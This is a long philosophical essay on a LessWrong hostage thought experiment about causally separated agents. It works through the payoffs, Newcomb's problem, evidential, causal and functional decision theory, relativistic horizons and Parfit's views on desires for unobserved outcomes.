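# Sparing a Hostage When the Other Side Can Never Know: Prediction, Commitment, Reciprocity and Virtue

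## The hostage case and the dispute over it

The hostage case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. Two agents each end up holding someone the other loves, then move so far apart that neither can affect the other or ever learn what the other does. Each agent would be slightly worse off if he treated his hostage well and slightly better off if he used the hostage for his own ends, but he cares far more about what happens to his own loved one. The puzzle is whether that concern gives either agent a reason to treat his hostage well.

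In May 2012, a user called wedrifid proposed the case on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The discussion took place under *[SEQ RERUN] Living in Many Worlds*, a post that reopened for comment a 2008 essay by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay concerned the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and nobody in one branch can observe another. A second user, asr, had remarked that this interpretation and its rivals predict the same observations, and argued that it should therefore be possible to justify any course of action without believing in unobservable parts of the universe. wedrifid tried to show otherwise with an example that involves someone travelling very fast and doesn't depend on quantum mechanics.

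### The exchange of May 2012

In wedrifid's story, an agent (here called the counterpart) accelerates rapidly away from you, taking someone you care about and leaving behind someone he cares about. This report calls the person left with you the hostage, though nobody in the story has made a threat. The counterpart leaves your future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal sent from here and now could still reach at the speed of light. The two of you know enough about each other to make predictions about each other's behaviour. Each of you can be kind to the other's loved one, which leaves you slightly worse off overall and the other significantly better off, or exploit them for a slight gain. You also know that the counterpart follows updateless decision theory (UDT), roughly the view that one should act on whatever policy looked best from one's starting beliefs. According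 to wedrifid, someone who treats the unobservable as unreal will exploit the hostage and end up worse off as a result.

Strictly, if he leaves your future light cone, you can no longer reach him, but he may still be able to reach you. The puzzle requires that neither can reach the other, and asr read it that way, describing the two as "causally separated". The commenters disagreed about what physics this would require. One thought it impossible in the flat spacetime of special relativity, so that the story would need a universe whose expansion is accelerating (as ours probably is). Another pointed out that it is enough for two agents to accelerate forever in opposite directions. This is correct, because a light signal sent late enough never catches up with something that never stops accelerating. The fuel needed would be wildly impractical, but the set-up breaks no law of physics.

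Another objection was that the story has nothing to do with many worlds. If every outcome happens somewhere, the objector said, then both agents do both things, and even a rule with excellent odds loses in some branches, so nobody can call a policy a mistake outright. The reply was that wedrifid had aimed the story at asr's claim about the unobservable and had deliberately kept to ordinary motion. Whichever side was right, the hostage case still applies, because your loved one is in one definite place in this universe, being treated well or badly, and you can't get there.

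asr's reply to the case itself was that his instinct was to spare the loved one, but "on virtue-ethics grounds", meaning roughly that a decent person would, and not because of any unspoken bargain with the counterpart. He also doubted that such a counterpart could exist, since as he understood it no computation could carry out UDT. Then he made a point about evidence. What the other party decides makes no difference to what he should do with a hostage, he said; what matters is "my judgement of them right before we became causally separated", and he was sceptical that a decision he made after the separation was useful evidence on that point. The remark is compressed. The most natural way to spell it out is that whatever the two agents knew or guessed about each other, they had settled by the time they parted, and what one of them does with a hostage much later is a poor guide to it.

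asr changed the case in two places, probably without meaning to. wedrifid had offered a choice between kindness and exploitation, and asr answered that he would not kill. Hardly anyone would kill a captive for a slight gain, so an instinct against killing tells us little about the milder choice that wedrifid described. A person might recoil from killing the hostage and still be quite willing to put them to work. The other change concerns prediction. wedrifid asked only that each agent be able to make predictions about the other, which is something weather forecasters manage with a good many errors. An objection from computability bites hardest on an agent who must get the answer right in every possible case, and much less on one who is right seven times in ten.

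asr had one more question. He could think of plenty of reasons to take unrealised possibilities into account, such as the worry that people would judge him reckless or dishonourable, but these all run through ordinary cause and effect. Where was the case in which he would care about an interaction that was not causal? The commenter who answered him said that the hostage case was such a case. The difficult part, on this answer, is making the predictions, and that is difficult but possible. The commenter then added the boldest claim in the exchange: anyone capable of "one-boxing" in Newcomb's problem, a famous puzzle about prediction, must in consistency also be kind to the hostage, and anyone who fails to do either has a faulty way of making decisions.

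A later comment, whose writer described a difference of opinion with wedrifid, put the disagreement more calmly. The writer did not believe that agents benefit from considering acausal trade, an exchange in which each party does something for the other based only on prediction. The comment said that you never need to worry about unobservable things if you confine yourself to agents who physically interact, but that worrying about them can make sense otherwise. That seems a fair account of how the two sides differ. It also moves the dispute from physics into decision theory, where calculations can help.

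### The payoffs

wedrifid gave no figures, only "slight" and "significant". Suppose, for illustration, that kindness costs the agent who holds the hostage 1 unit of whatever he values and gives the other agent 10, and that exploitation gives the holder 1 and the other agent nothing. Then:

- If both are kind, each pays 1 and receives 10, which leaves him with 9.
- If both exploit, each gains 1 and receives nothing, which leaves him with 1.
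- If one exploits while the other is kind, the exploiter has 1 + 10 = 11 and the kind agent has −1.

In the table your own payoff comes first and the counterpart's second.

| | Counterpart is kind | Counterpart exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **You are kind** | 9, 9 | −1, 11 |
| **You exploit** | 11, −1 | 1, 1 |

The hostage's welfare affects these calculations only because the agent who loves the hostage cares about it. The table does not settle whether you morally ought to care about the hostage directly.

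This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police separate two accomplices and offer each the chance to testify against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever his partner does, but both do worse if both testify than if both keep quiet. The hostage case has the same structure. If your counterpart is kind, you get 11 by exploiting and 9 by being kind. If he exploits, you get 1 by exploiting and −1 by being kind. Exploiting gets you 2 more whatever he does, which makes it the dominant option. But two agents who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 9 each.

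People often escape dilemmas like this, usually because they meet again. In a repeated game, a partner can respond to bad behaviour in the next round, which gives each player an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. The hostage case has only one round, so the other side can never respond.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that the thread appealed to, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the usual version, you face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that you would one-box. Nozick asked readers to imagine having "enormous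 confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, gave the predictor a 90 percent success rate, which makes it possible to calculate the expected payoffs.

If you take one box, the chance that the predictor foresaw it and put the million there is 90 percent, so you can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If you take both, the chance that the million is there is only 10 percent, so you can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. These expected values strongly favor taking one box. But the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. If it is there, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing.

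Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the best expected results, given that you do it. Its followers let the probability of the million depend on which act they are considering, as in the first set of sums, so they take one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act that causes the best results. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box, so its followers use the same probability of the million for both acts, whatever they think it is, and take both boxes.

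The strongest support for CDT comes from a different example of Nozick's, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease, and the gene that causes it also inclines people towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to have the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, and it's hard to disagree. Joe's choice may be a sign of who his father was, but it can't change that. Two-boxers think that one-boxers make the same mistake.

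One-boxers point out that they end up richer, and ask how two-boxing can then be the rational choice. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gives better options to people who are going to choose badly. The dispute is unresolved. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take his thousand. For each prisoner, the other's choice plays the role of the prediction. Lewis added that the prediction can happen before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. This suits the hostage case well, because the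 two agents are so far apart that there may be no fact about which of them decided first.

The hostage payoffs fit Lewis's pattern exactly. The baseline is −1, your payoff if you are kind and the counterpart is not. Exploiting adds 2 whatever he does, and his kindness adds 10 whatever you do. The 2 corresponds to the thousand and the 10 to the million. Not everybody accepts that the two problems are the same (Schmidtz and Wright expressly make no claim of equivalence), but the arithmetic is the same.

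CDT recommends exploitation. Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart is kind. Your act has no effect on *p*, so kindness is worth 10*p* − 1 to you and exploitation is worth 10*p* + 1, which is 2 more for every value of *p*. A friend who could see both places at once and considered only your payoffs would also advise you to exploit, whatever the counterpart had done.

On EDT, the probability that your counterpart is kind may depend on which act you choose. If *a* is the probability that he is kind given that you are, and *b* is the probability that he is kind given that you exploit, then kindness is worth 10*a* − 1 and exploitation is worth 10*b* + 1. Kindness is better when *a* − *b* is greater than 0.2, which means he must be more than 20 percentage points more likely to be kind if you are kind than if you exploit. If he is equally likely to make the same choice as you whichever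 you choose, that likelihood has to be above 60 percent. At 70 percent, kindness is worth 6 and exploitation 4. At 90 percent, they are worth 8 and 2.

Lewis gave the general rule. Let *r* be the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. The two theories recommend different choices once your estimate of the prediction's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. For Newcomb's dollars that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. For the hostage payoffs *r* is 2/10, which gives 0.6 again. If exploitation also took 10 from the other agent, and killing the hostage would surely take more than that, 20 would be at stake instead of 10 and the threshold would fall to 0.55.

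So the thread's claim about consistency holds only when the link between the two agents is strong enough for the stakes. With a predictor who is right 55 percent of the time, taking one box is worth $550,000 under EDT and taking both is worth $451,000, so a follower of EDT takes one. But with a counterpart who matches their choice 55 percent of the time, kindness is worth 4.5 and exploitation 5.5, so the same person exploits without being inconsistent.

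It also doesn't persuade anyone who two-boxes. Lewis agreed that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma call for the same answer, but he thought it rational to take the thousand in both, however reliable the prediction and however alike the partners. Schmidtz and Wright, by contrast, would take one box if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction. The hostage case rules out that influence, because the story includes causal separation from the start. On their view, then, an agent who was sure of his situation and cared only about the payoffs in the table would exploit.

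The argument that you should be kind to the hostage for the sake of your own loved one depends on four premises.

1. What happens to your loved one still gives you reasons to act after causal separation, even though you will never learn of it. asr's opening remark about the unobservable put this in question.
2. There is dependence between the two choices: the counterpart's choice would differ, or is likelier to differ, if yours did, although you do not cause it. With the payoffs above, he must be more than 20 percentage points likelier to be kind if you are. asr doubted that a choice made after the separation is good evidence of anything settled before it.
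3. A counterpart who can predict you well enough to create that dependence is possible.
4. You should keep to the policy you would have chosen before the separation, even now, when your act can no longer bring about anything at the other end. A follower of CDT can grant the first three premises, reject this one, and exploit the hostage.

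## Whether a loved one beyond all contact still counts

wedrifid's answer to asr ran together three claims about the person whom the counterpart took away. She still exists. How she fares still matters to you. And your choice about the hostage has some bearing on how she fares. You can accept the first and reject the second, or accept both and reject the third, so each needs its own argument.

### The photon and the colony ship

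A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Living in Many Worlds* pointed readers to Yudkowsky's (2008) *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, which gives an example without captives. Yudkowsky imagined sending a photon, a particle of light, into one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, eventually nothing that happens to the photon can affect him. Even aliens who caught it and raced back to tell him would never arrive. He thought it silly to suppose that the photon vanishes at that moment. It was harder to explain why believing the photon still exists doesn't permit belief in any invisible thing one likes.

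He explained that we primarily believe a set of general laws, which we can test on things within reach and which imply that the photon continues to exist. He called this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing for no reason that a speck of dust had absorbed this particular photon would be belief in an "additional invisible", which he considered unjustified. He also didn't think that unseen things made a theory more complex, because he measured complexity by the length of the computer program that would simulate the universe, not by how much memory it needs. By that measure, a rule that deletes whatever drifts out of reach makes a theory more complex, even though adding a billion galaxies that obey the same equations does not.

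Yudkowsky's *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) explains how we can talk about something beyond all contact. If you saw a shipyard that built a ship, and the ship has since gone over the horizon, you can trace causes back from your eyes to the shipyard and then forward to the ship. In the hostage case, you saw the counterpart take your loved one aboard. That event caused your memory of it and also put her wherever she is now.

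This is good reason to think that she exists, but no reason to think that she is happy. Unless you know something about the counterpart's character, believing that he is being kind to her is as unfounded as the belief in the speck of dust.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that even the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it permanently leaves the set of things that interact with him. He said existence is "a relationship between two or more things", and he considered it irrelevant whether the photon exists relative to anything else. He also said Yudkowsky had no right to cite the conservation of energy, because that law rests on observation and we would have to drop it if energy did vanish.

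The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky only needs the evidence to favor the plain law over one with an exception for distant things. The law can still be open to revision. The relational definition has a worse problem, because it leaves open whether the loved one matters. She exists relative to the counterpart and to herself, and if he mistreats her it will hurt as much as it would have next door. Another commenter asked whether a passenger on the departing ship should worry that the Earth will stop existing behind him. If "exists" only means "can affect me", we can accept the critic's use of the word and still ask whether she is in pain and whether we should care.

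### Wanting what you will never learn

Another commenter on the same essay said that he did care about things he would never observe. He imagined putting someone in a black box that would torture them for fifty years and then destroy all the evidence, and he still counted this as very bad. Nearly everyone would agree, though part of the horror may come from his own part in it. In a cleaner example, he would only want something for another person.

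Parfit (1984) gives an example in *Reasons and Persons*. He meets a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, the stranger has a disease that people believe to be fatal, and she later recovers without his ever hearing of it. He still gets what he wanted, in the sense that matters to theories of desire. As Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, a desire can be fulfilled without any feeling of fulfilment, so long as the desired thing happens.

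But Parfit thought it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better. He preferred the Success Theory, on which only desires about your own life count towards how well it goes. His next example is very close to the hostage case. An exile can't communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never learns of it, on the Success Theory that is not bad for *him*. But if the children's lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him even if he never learns of it, because he wanted to be a successful parent and he wasn't.

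Heathwood doubts that Parfit was right to draw the line at desires about one's own life. A fan's desire that his team win isn't about his own life, yet a victory seems to be good for him. According to Heathwood, the problem of desires for such remote things still has no generally accepted solution.

The hostage case doesn't require settling whether a loved one's unseen fate affects how well your own life goes, provided the payoffs can measure more than your own well-being. In the illustrative figures, the counterpart's kindness to your loved one is worth 10 to you. If that 10 had to be a benefit to your own life, and we followed the Success Theory on the avalanche, it would drop to 0. You would then get −1 for being kind and 1 for exploiting, whatever the counterpart did, and there would be no dilemma. But the 10 can stand for how much you care about your loved one. Parfit argued that some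 concerns for things other than one's own good are no less rational than self-interest, even when acting on them makes one's own life worse. For example, a mother can rationally pay for life insurance knowing she won't be alive when it pays out.

Some concerns for a loved one end when contact becomes impossible. Parfit noted that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still feel like it then. He thought that many of the desires we hold for the sake of satisfaction are like this. So if all you wanted was the comfort of knowing that your loved one was well, you have nothing at stake once news can no longer reach you. A fair test of whether that was all you wanted is whether you would accept a convincing false report of her happiness in place of her actual happiness, and I suspect few parents would.

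### Why existence and concern are not enough

Suppose you value the counterpart's kindness to her at *V* instead of the illustrative 10. Your own kindness is then worth the 2 you give up only if *V*, multiplied by how much more likely he is to be kind if you are, exceeds 2. Since a probability can't rise by more than 1, *V* must be more than 2. If *V* is 0, because she no longer exists or because you no longer care, no link between the two choices, however tight, can make kindness worth it. The argument from your own concerns therefore needs both of the first two claims.

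It also needs the third. A follower of causal decision theory can't affect what happens at the other end, so for him the rise is zero, and exploitation stays ahead by 2 whether *V* is 10 or 10 million. He can be certain that his daughter is alive, love her more than anything, and still put the hostage to work. wedrifid warned that people who treat the unobservable as unreal will exploit. That is true of someone moved only by these payoffs, but believing that the unobservable is real isn't enough to make him spare the hostage.

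The colony ship example, which Yudkowsky added at the end of his essay, doesn't close this gap. He asked whether it would be worth launching a ship to a faraway supercluster so that people could live there happily, if by the time they arrived they could never send a message back. One commenter pointed out that the colony is in your future light cone at launch, but no later version of you is in the colony's. The launch therefore causes the colonists' happiness, and a follower of CDT who cares about them will launch. In the hostage case, your loved one is already beyond your causal reach when you decide.

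The colony ship is therefore the better example for replying to asr's original remark. It shows, without relying on any disputed decision theory, that justifying an action can require a belief about things you will never observe.

asr himself came to put the disagreement in the third claim, since the later comment that traced it to acausal trade is evidently his. His remark there, that nobody who sticks to physically interacting agents has to worry about unobservables, is a little too strong. The colonists never affect you, but you affect them. It holds if "interacting" means that influence runs both ways. On the main point he seems to be right, since neither he nor wedrifid had to deny that the loved one exists.

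### Eight months at one g

The separation itself takes surprisingly little time. Suppose the two agents leave the same point together, in opposite directions, each in a ship that accelerates at a constant one *g*, so that he feels his normal weight. Gibbs (1996) gives the equations for such a ship. If we count time in years and distance in light years, the speed of light is 1 and *g* is about 1.03. When a ship's own clock reads *T*, observers who stayed at the starting point measure:

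- distance travelled = (cosh *gT* − 1)/*g*
- time elapsed = (sinh *gT*)/*g*

Here cosh *x* = (exp(*x*) + exp(−*x*))/2, sinh *x* = (exp(*x*) − exp(−*x*))/2, and exp(*x*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

Positions along the line of flight are positive on your side of the start and negative on the counterpart's. A light signal you send back towards him moves one light year in the negative direction each year, so its position plus the time elapsed stays constant. If you send it when your clock reads *T*, that constant is the sum of the two expressions above, or (exp(*gT*) − 1)/*g*.

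The counterpart's position is minus the distance he has travelled. When his clock reads *T*′, his position plus the time elapsed is (1 − exp(−*gT*′))/*g*. This sum grows as he flies but never reaches 1/*g*.

Your signal reaches him when the two sums are equal. That can happen only if exp(*gT*) − 1 is less than 1, so *T* must be less than (ln 2)/*g*, which is 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then each ship is moving at 60 percent of the speed of light and is about a quarter of a light year from the start. A signal you send after six months reaches the counterpart when his clock reads about thirteen months. If you send one at exactly eight months, he waits more than four years for it, and if you send it a week later, it never arrives. The same limit applies to his signals to you and, because nothing travels faster than light, to any other kind of influence.

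The two ships lose all contact only if both accelerate. In *The Rindler Horizon*, Egan analysed a passenger, Adam, who steps off an accelerating ship and drifts while his friend Eve stays aboard. No signal Adam sends after a certain time (just under a year at one *g*) can catch the ship, but Eve's signals can still reach him. In wedrifid's original wording, only the counterpart accelerates away, so he could send you news of your loved one for the rest of your life.

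Egan also notes that the barrier lasts only as long as the acceleration does. If the counterpart ever shuts off his engine, your old signals will catch up with him, and an agent who expects that may have an ordinary reason to behave well. To rule out that reason, the ships must keep accelerating at least until both captives are dead. By Gibbs's formula, a ship with a perfect engine needs exp(*gT*) − 1 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of payload. That is one kilogram after eight months, 233 tonnes after twelve years, and more than a hundred times the mass of the Earth after sixty years.

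The expansion of the universe could keep the agents apart without any fuel. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines our event horizon as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in images like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, and we will never see them as they are today. But such a horizon exists only if the expansion is accelerating, as *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes, and the future of that acceleration is less certain than it looked in 2008. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), a review of challenges to the standard cosmological model, describes evidence that dark energy, the supposed cause of the acceleration, is changing over time. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) concluded that dark energy is decaying,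 and one model they examined favoured a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. The acceleration may still well go on forever, and the case of the two rockets doesn't depend on whether it does.

### If both choices happen anyway

The thread's many-worlds objection was that each agent makes each choice in some branch, so nobody can call either choice a mistake. The objector added that the kind of invisible thing asr had been talking about, a person who has flown out of range, is not in another branch.

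The rocket calculation requires special relativity and two engines, which supports the reply that the case depends only on ordinary motion. Someone who thinks quantum mechanics describes a single world therefore faces the same choice about the hostage.

The objection also fails on its own terms, because it would excuse almost anything. There are presumably branches in which a drunk driver gets home safely and a sober one crashes, but nobody takes that as a defence of drunk driving. A policy should be judged by how much weight its good and bad branches carry, and on the usual understanding of many-worlds those weights match the ordinary probabilities. A policy that does badly in 99.99 percent of the weight is a bad policy, even though it succeeds in some branches. In the hostage case, the probability *p* that the counterpart is kind becomes the share of the weight in which he is kind. Your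 loved one does well in that share and badly in the rest, so the expected payoffs are unchanged.

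## Whether your choice tells you anything about the counterpart's

However much you love someone who is out of reach, sparing the hostage helps you only if it makes it more likely, in some sense, that she is well. Your choice can't cause her to be well, because you are causally separated from her. It may still be evidence of how she is doing, and some philosophers think there is a third kind of link, which is stronger than evidence but isn't causation.

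### Cause, sign and shared procedure

Suppose the counterpart took a sample of your blood before he left, and will be kind only if it carries a certain gene. Eighty percent of people who are kind to hostages have the gene, as do 20 percent of people who exploit them. You don't know your own result. You should be 80 percent confident that he is kind if you are kind, but only 20 percent confident if you exploit your hostage. With the illustrative payoffs, a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) values kindness at 7 and exploitation at 3, so he is kind. Joe used the same reasoning to choose a career based on his father's disease, and it looks just as odd here, because your choice can't change whether you have the gene.

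Suppose the counterpart made a rough copy of whatever in your brain makes decisions of this sort, and the copy matches you only 80 percent of the time. He ran it on a description of the hostage case and will be kind only if it spared the hostage. The sums come out at 7 and 3 again, but now his behaviour depends on the answer that your own way of deciding gives. Similarly, two calculators working out 7 × 8 agree because they are doing the same sum, even though neither affects the other.

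Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on this third kind of link. Its followers choose as if they were choosing the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside a copy or a good enough prediction. They are kind in the copying case but exploit in the blood-test case, because their decision procedure doesn't determine their genes. Followers of EDT are kind in both cases, and followers of causal decision theory (CDT) exploit in both. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, FDT's proponents argue that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

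The argument for kindness needs the counterpart's choice to depend on yours, but EDT and FDT understand that dependence differently. A follower of EDT needs only that the counterpart is more likely to be kind if you are. A follower of FDT also needs this to be true because something on the counterpart's side tracks your reasoning.

### How strong the link must be

Let *c* be what kindness costs you, *g* what you gain by exploiting, and *B* what the counterpart's kindness is worth to you. With *a* and *b* again as the chances that he is kind if you are kind and if you exploit, kindness is worth *aB* − *c* and exploitation *bB* + *g*. Kindness comes out ahead when

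*a* − *b* > (*c* + *g*)/*B*

which is the familiar 0.2 for the illustrative payoffs, and amounts to 60 percent accuracy if he is equally likely to match you either way.

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters. Suppose a near-saint is kind 95 percent of the time to people who are kind and 80 percent of the time to people who exploit. The difference is 0.15, kindness is worth 8.5 and exploitation 9, so a follower of EDT exploits the saint's loved one. Suppose a brute is kind 30 percent of the time to kind people and 5 percent of the time to exploiters. The difference is 0.25, kindness is worth 2 and exploitation 1.5, so the same person spares the brute's loved one, even though he expects that the brute will probably mistreat his. Most people would find that backwards. It happens because the saint is kind to exploiters almost as often as to kind people, which leaves little incentive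 to be kind to him.

Lewis's measure of reliability allows for this lopsidedness. In the hostage case, it is the average of the chance that the counterpart matches you if you are kind (*a*) and the chance that he matches you if you exploit (1 − *b*). The average is 57.5 percent for the saint, just below the 60 percent line, and 62.5 percent for the brute, just above it.

The hostage case would have a threshold as low as the 50.05 percent of Newcomb's problem only if the counterpart's kindness were worth 2,000 to you instead of 10. wedrifid's "slight" and "significant" probably don't describe a ratio as large as a thousand to one.

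The thread's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to a one-boxer whose predictor is right only 55 percent of the time. Nor does it apply to many who trust a far better predictor, if they took one box for some reason other than the evidence. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers followed EDT. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning would have them take one box even if both boxes were transparent. Under EDT, you would take both in that case, because you can see whether the million is there and your choice is no longer evidence of anything. The students' argument was about committing to one box. Someone who reasons that way has a reason to be kind to the hostage only if a commitment would have made a difference to the counterpart before he left, and it doesn't matter to him whether *a* exceeds *b* now.

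The charge of inconsistency is justified against someone who takes one box because of what that choice indicates and who also believes that his counterpart is more than 20 percentage points more likely to be kind if he himself is kind. wedrifid may have had such a person in mind, but he gave no reason to think that the two people's choices are so strongly linked.

### Are they the same problem?

The claim about consistency goes back to Lewis, who turned the prisoner's dilemma into a pair of Newcomb problems by removing details from Newcomb's story that he thought made no difference. He argued that nobody has to make a prediction, as long as your million depends on the outcome of some process that could be used to predict your choice. The best such process is to make a replica of you, put it in a replica of your predicament, and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be anything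 from an atom-for-atom duplicate to a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it doesn't have to be a good one. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position as you, such as your fellow prisoner. So if you get your million only when he leaves his thousand, you are in a Newcomb problem.

In the hostage case the counterpart is the replica.

Lewis's argument is sound, but it gives less reason to spare the hostage than the thread supposed. He conceded that a fellow prisoner's choice might not predict yours even to a low standard of reliability, because the two of you are unlike, because you are both apt to choose at random, or because the small prize is too large a fraction of the big one. Every theory then agrees that you should take the small prize. Lewis was still willing to call this a version of Newcomb's problem. So on his terms, the hostage case can be a Newcomb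 problem even if these payoffs give nobody in it a reason to be kind, whatever theory they follow.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denied that the two problems are the same. Lewis had said that prisoners' dilemmas are deplorably common in real life. Woodward replied that the common ones, such as trade barriers, price wars and overgrazed pastures, are repeated, often with the same partner. If you met Newcomb's predictor an unknown number of times and it predicted slightly better than chance, you would end up richer by leaving the thousand every time. He concluded that we shouldn't apply Lewis's advice to everyday dilemmas. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepted Lewis's model but advised taking one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if it happens once.

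None of this gives a reason to spare the hostage, because the dilemma happens only once. It may explain why some people take one box in Newcomb's problem, though. If they are tacitly imagining a long series of games, they can take one box in that problem and still exploit their counterpart in the hostage dilemma.

Another of Woodward's points is a stronger objection. In Nozick's version, you know that the predictor has often been right about you and about people like you, so your choice is the last in a series. Lewis's prisoner's dilemma includes no such record, and neither does the hostage case, so it is unclear what you would base your estimates of *a* and *b* on.

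A commenter under Wei Dai's (2009) *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* imagined an opponent who had already played one-shot dilemmas against humans, cats, dogs and stranger creatures, with known outcomes. Suppose that a hundred people have faced your counterpart. Twenty were kind, and he was kind to fifteen of them. Eighty exploited, and he was kind to eight of them. That puts *a* at 0.75 and *b* at 0.10, which makes the decision easy for a follower of EDT. But these rates apply to you only if he read those hundred people by something you share with them. If he reads humans well but cats badly, and you are a cat, his average over all opponents is no use to you.

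Wei Dai himself held that the two problems differ importantly in their incentives. Newcomb's predictor gains nothing by getting you wrong. Woodward also noticed this, and remarked that the predictor doesn't even seem to be an egoist. The counterpart, however, can gain by exploiting you. Suppose each agent reasons that the other will do as he does, and settles on kindness. Each can then notice that, if the other has settled on kindness, exploiting is worth 2 more. Both have a motive to look for this further step, but the one with more time or cunning may be the only one to take it.

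One answer is that looking for the further step is itself part of the choice, so an agent who looks for a way to cheat should expect a similar counterpart to be doing the same. This works for agents who are very similar, but it is much weaker when one of them can do thinking that the other can't anticipate. Even then, kindness can remain the better option on EDT. Suppose a counterpart would match you 90 percent of the time, except that in some fraction of the cases where he would have been kind to a kind person, he finds the further step and exploits instead. That fraction has to exceed two-thirds before *a* drops below 0.3 and exploitation becomes the better option.

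A more technical objection is about whether the situation still counts as a game. Players in a textbook game choose independently, so according to this objection, once your choice is a sign of the other player's, you are no longer playing against anyone and face an ordinary decision under uncertainty. This may well be right about how game theorists use the word "game", but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with the hostage, since the payoffs and the possible link between the choices are the same whatever we call the situation.

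### From identical programs to a stranger

The link is strongest in a case Joe Carlsmith describes. You are a deterministic computer program, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and gives you both the same inputs. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. The copy does whatever you do, so if you write a word on your whiteboard, the same word appears on the copy's. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the thousand, and that this case shows most clearly that CDT is wrong.

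With the hostage payoffs, the twins can only get 9 each or 1 each. A follower of CDT who is 99 percent sure that his copy will exploit calculates an expected value of −0.9 for kindness and 1.1 for exploitation. Yet he knows that if he is kind he will get 9. It is hard to see why he should act on a figure that he knows is wrong, and this is probably the most uncomfortable case for CDT. Lewis's advice to take the thousand already covered this case, since he applied it even to partners who are certain that they will decide alike.

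Followers of FDT need an account of what would happen if a procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, and this is difficult to provide. Suppose both programs exploit. Would the copy have been kind if you had been? The program was always going to exploit on those inputs, so the question is what would follow if it did something that its own code rules out. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the copy would have been kind and that it would not. The calculators raise the same puzzle, because it isn't clear what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 54. Followers of EDT avoid this problem, since they need only the probabilities they have before they know what they will do.

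Real agents are not perfect copies, so it matters how quickly your choice stops telling you about your counterpart's as the differences between you grow. Small differences may not matter much. If your copy wears a red hat and you wear a blue one, you will probably still choose alike. A light showing that he has already chosen may matter more, because some people stop feeling responsible for the outcome when they see the light. Either of you can also break the link by rolling dice to decide, as long as the dice weren't copied too.

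Your choice can be evidence about your counterpart's even if his mind isn't a copy of yours. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that only a copy of your entire mind would draw the same silly picture on the whiteboard as you, but it's much easier to find creatures that make the same choice in one limited problem. This makes the argument worth considering for people as well as software. Your counterpart can differ from you in language, taste and temper, as long as he makes this one decision the way you do.

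A simple model shows how much of this you need. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the counterpart settles the matter by the same procedure as you and so makes the same choice. Otherwise his choice has nothing to do with yours, and he is kind with some fixed probability *k*. Then:

- if you are kind, the chance that he is kind is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*k*
- if you exploit, the chance that he is kind is *b* = (1 − *s*)*k*

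The difference is *s*, whatever *k* is. So with the illustrative payoffs, you should be kind if there is more than a one in five chance that he decides as you do. For stakes like Newcomb's, a one in a thousand chance would be enough.

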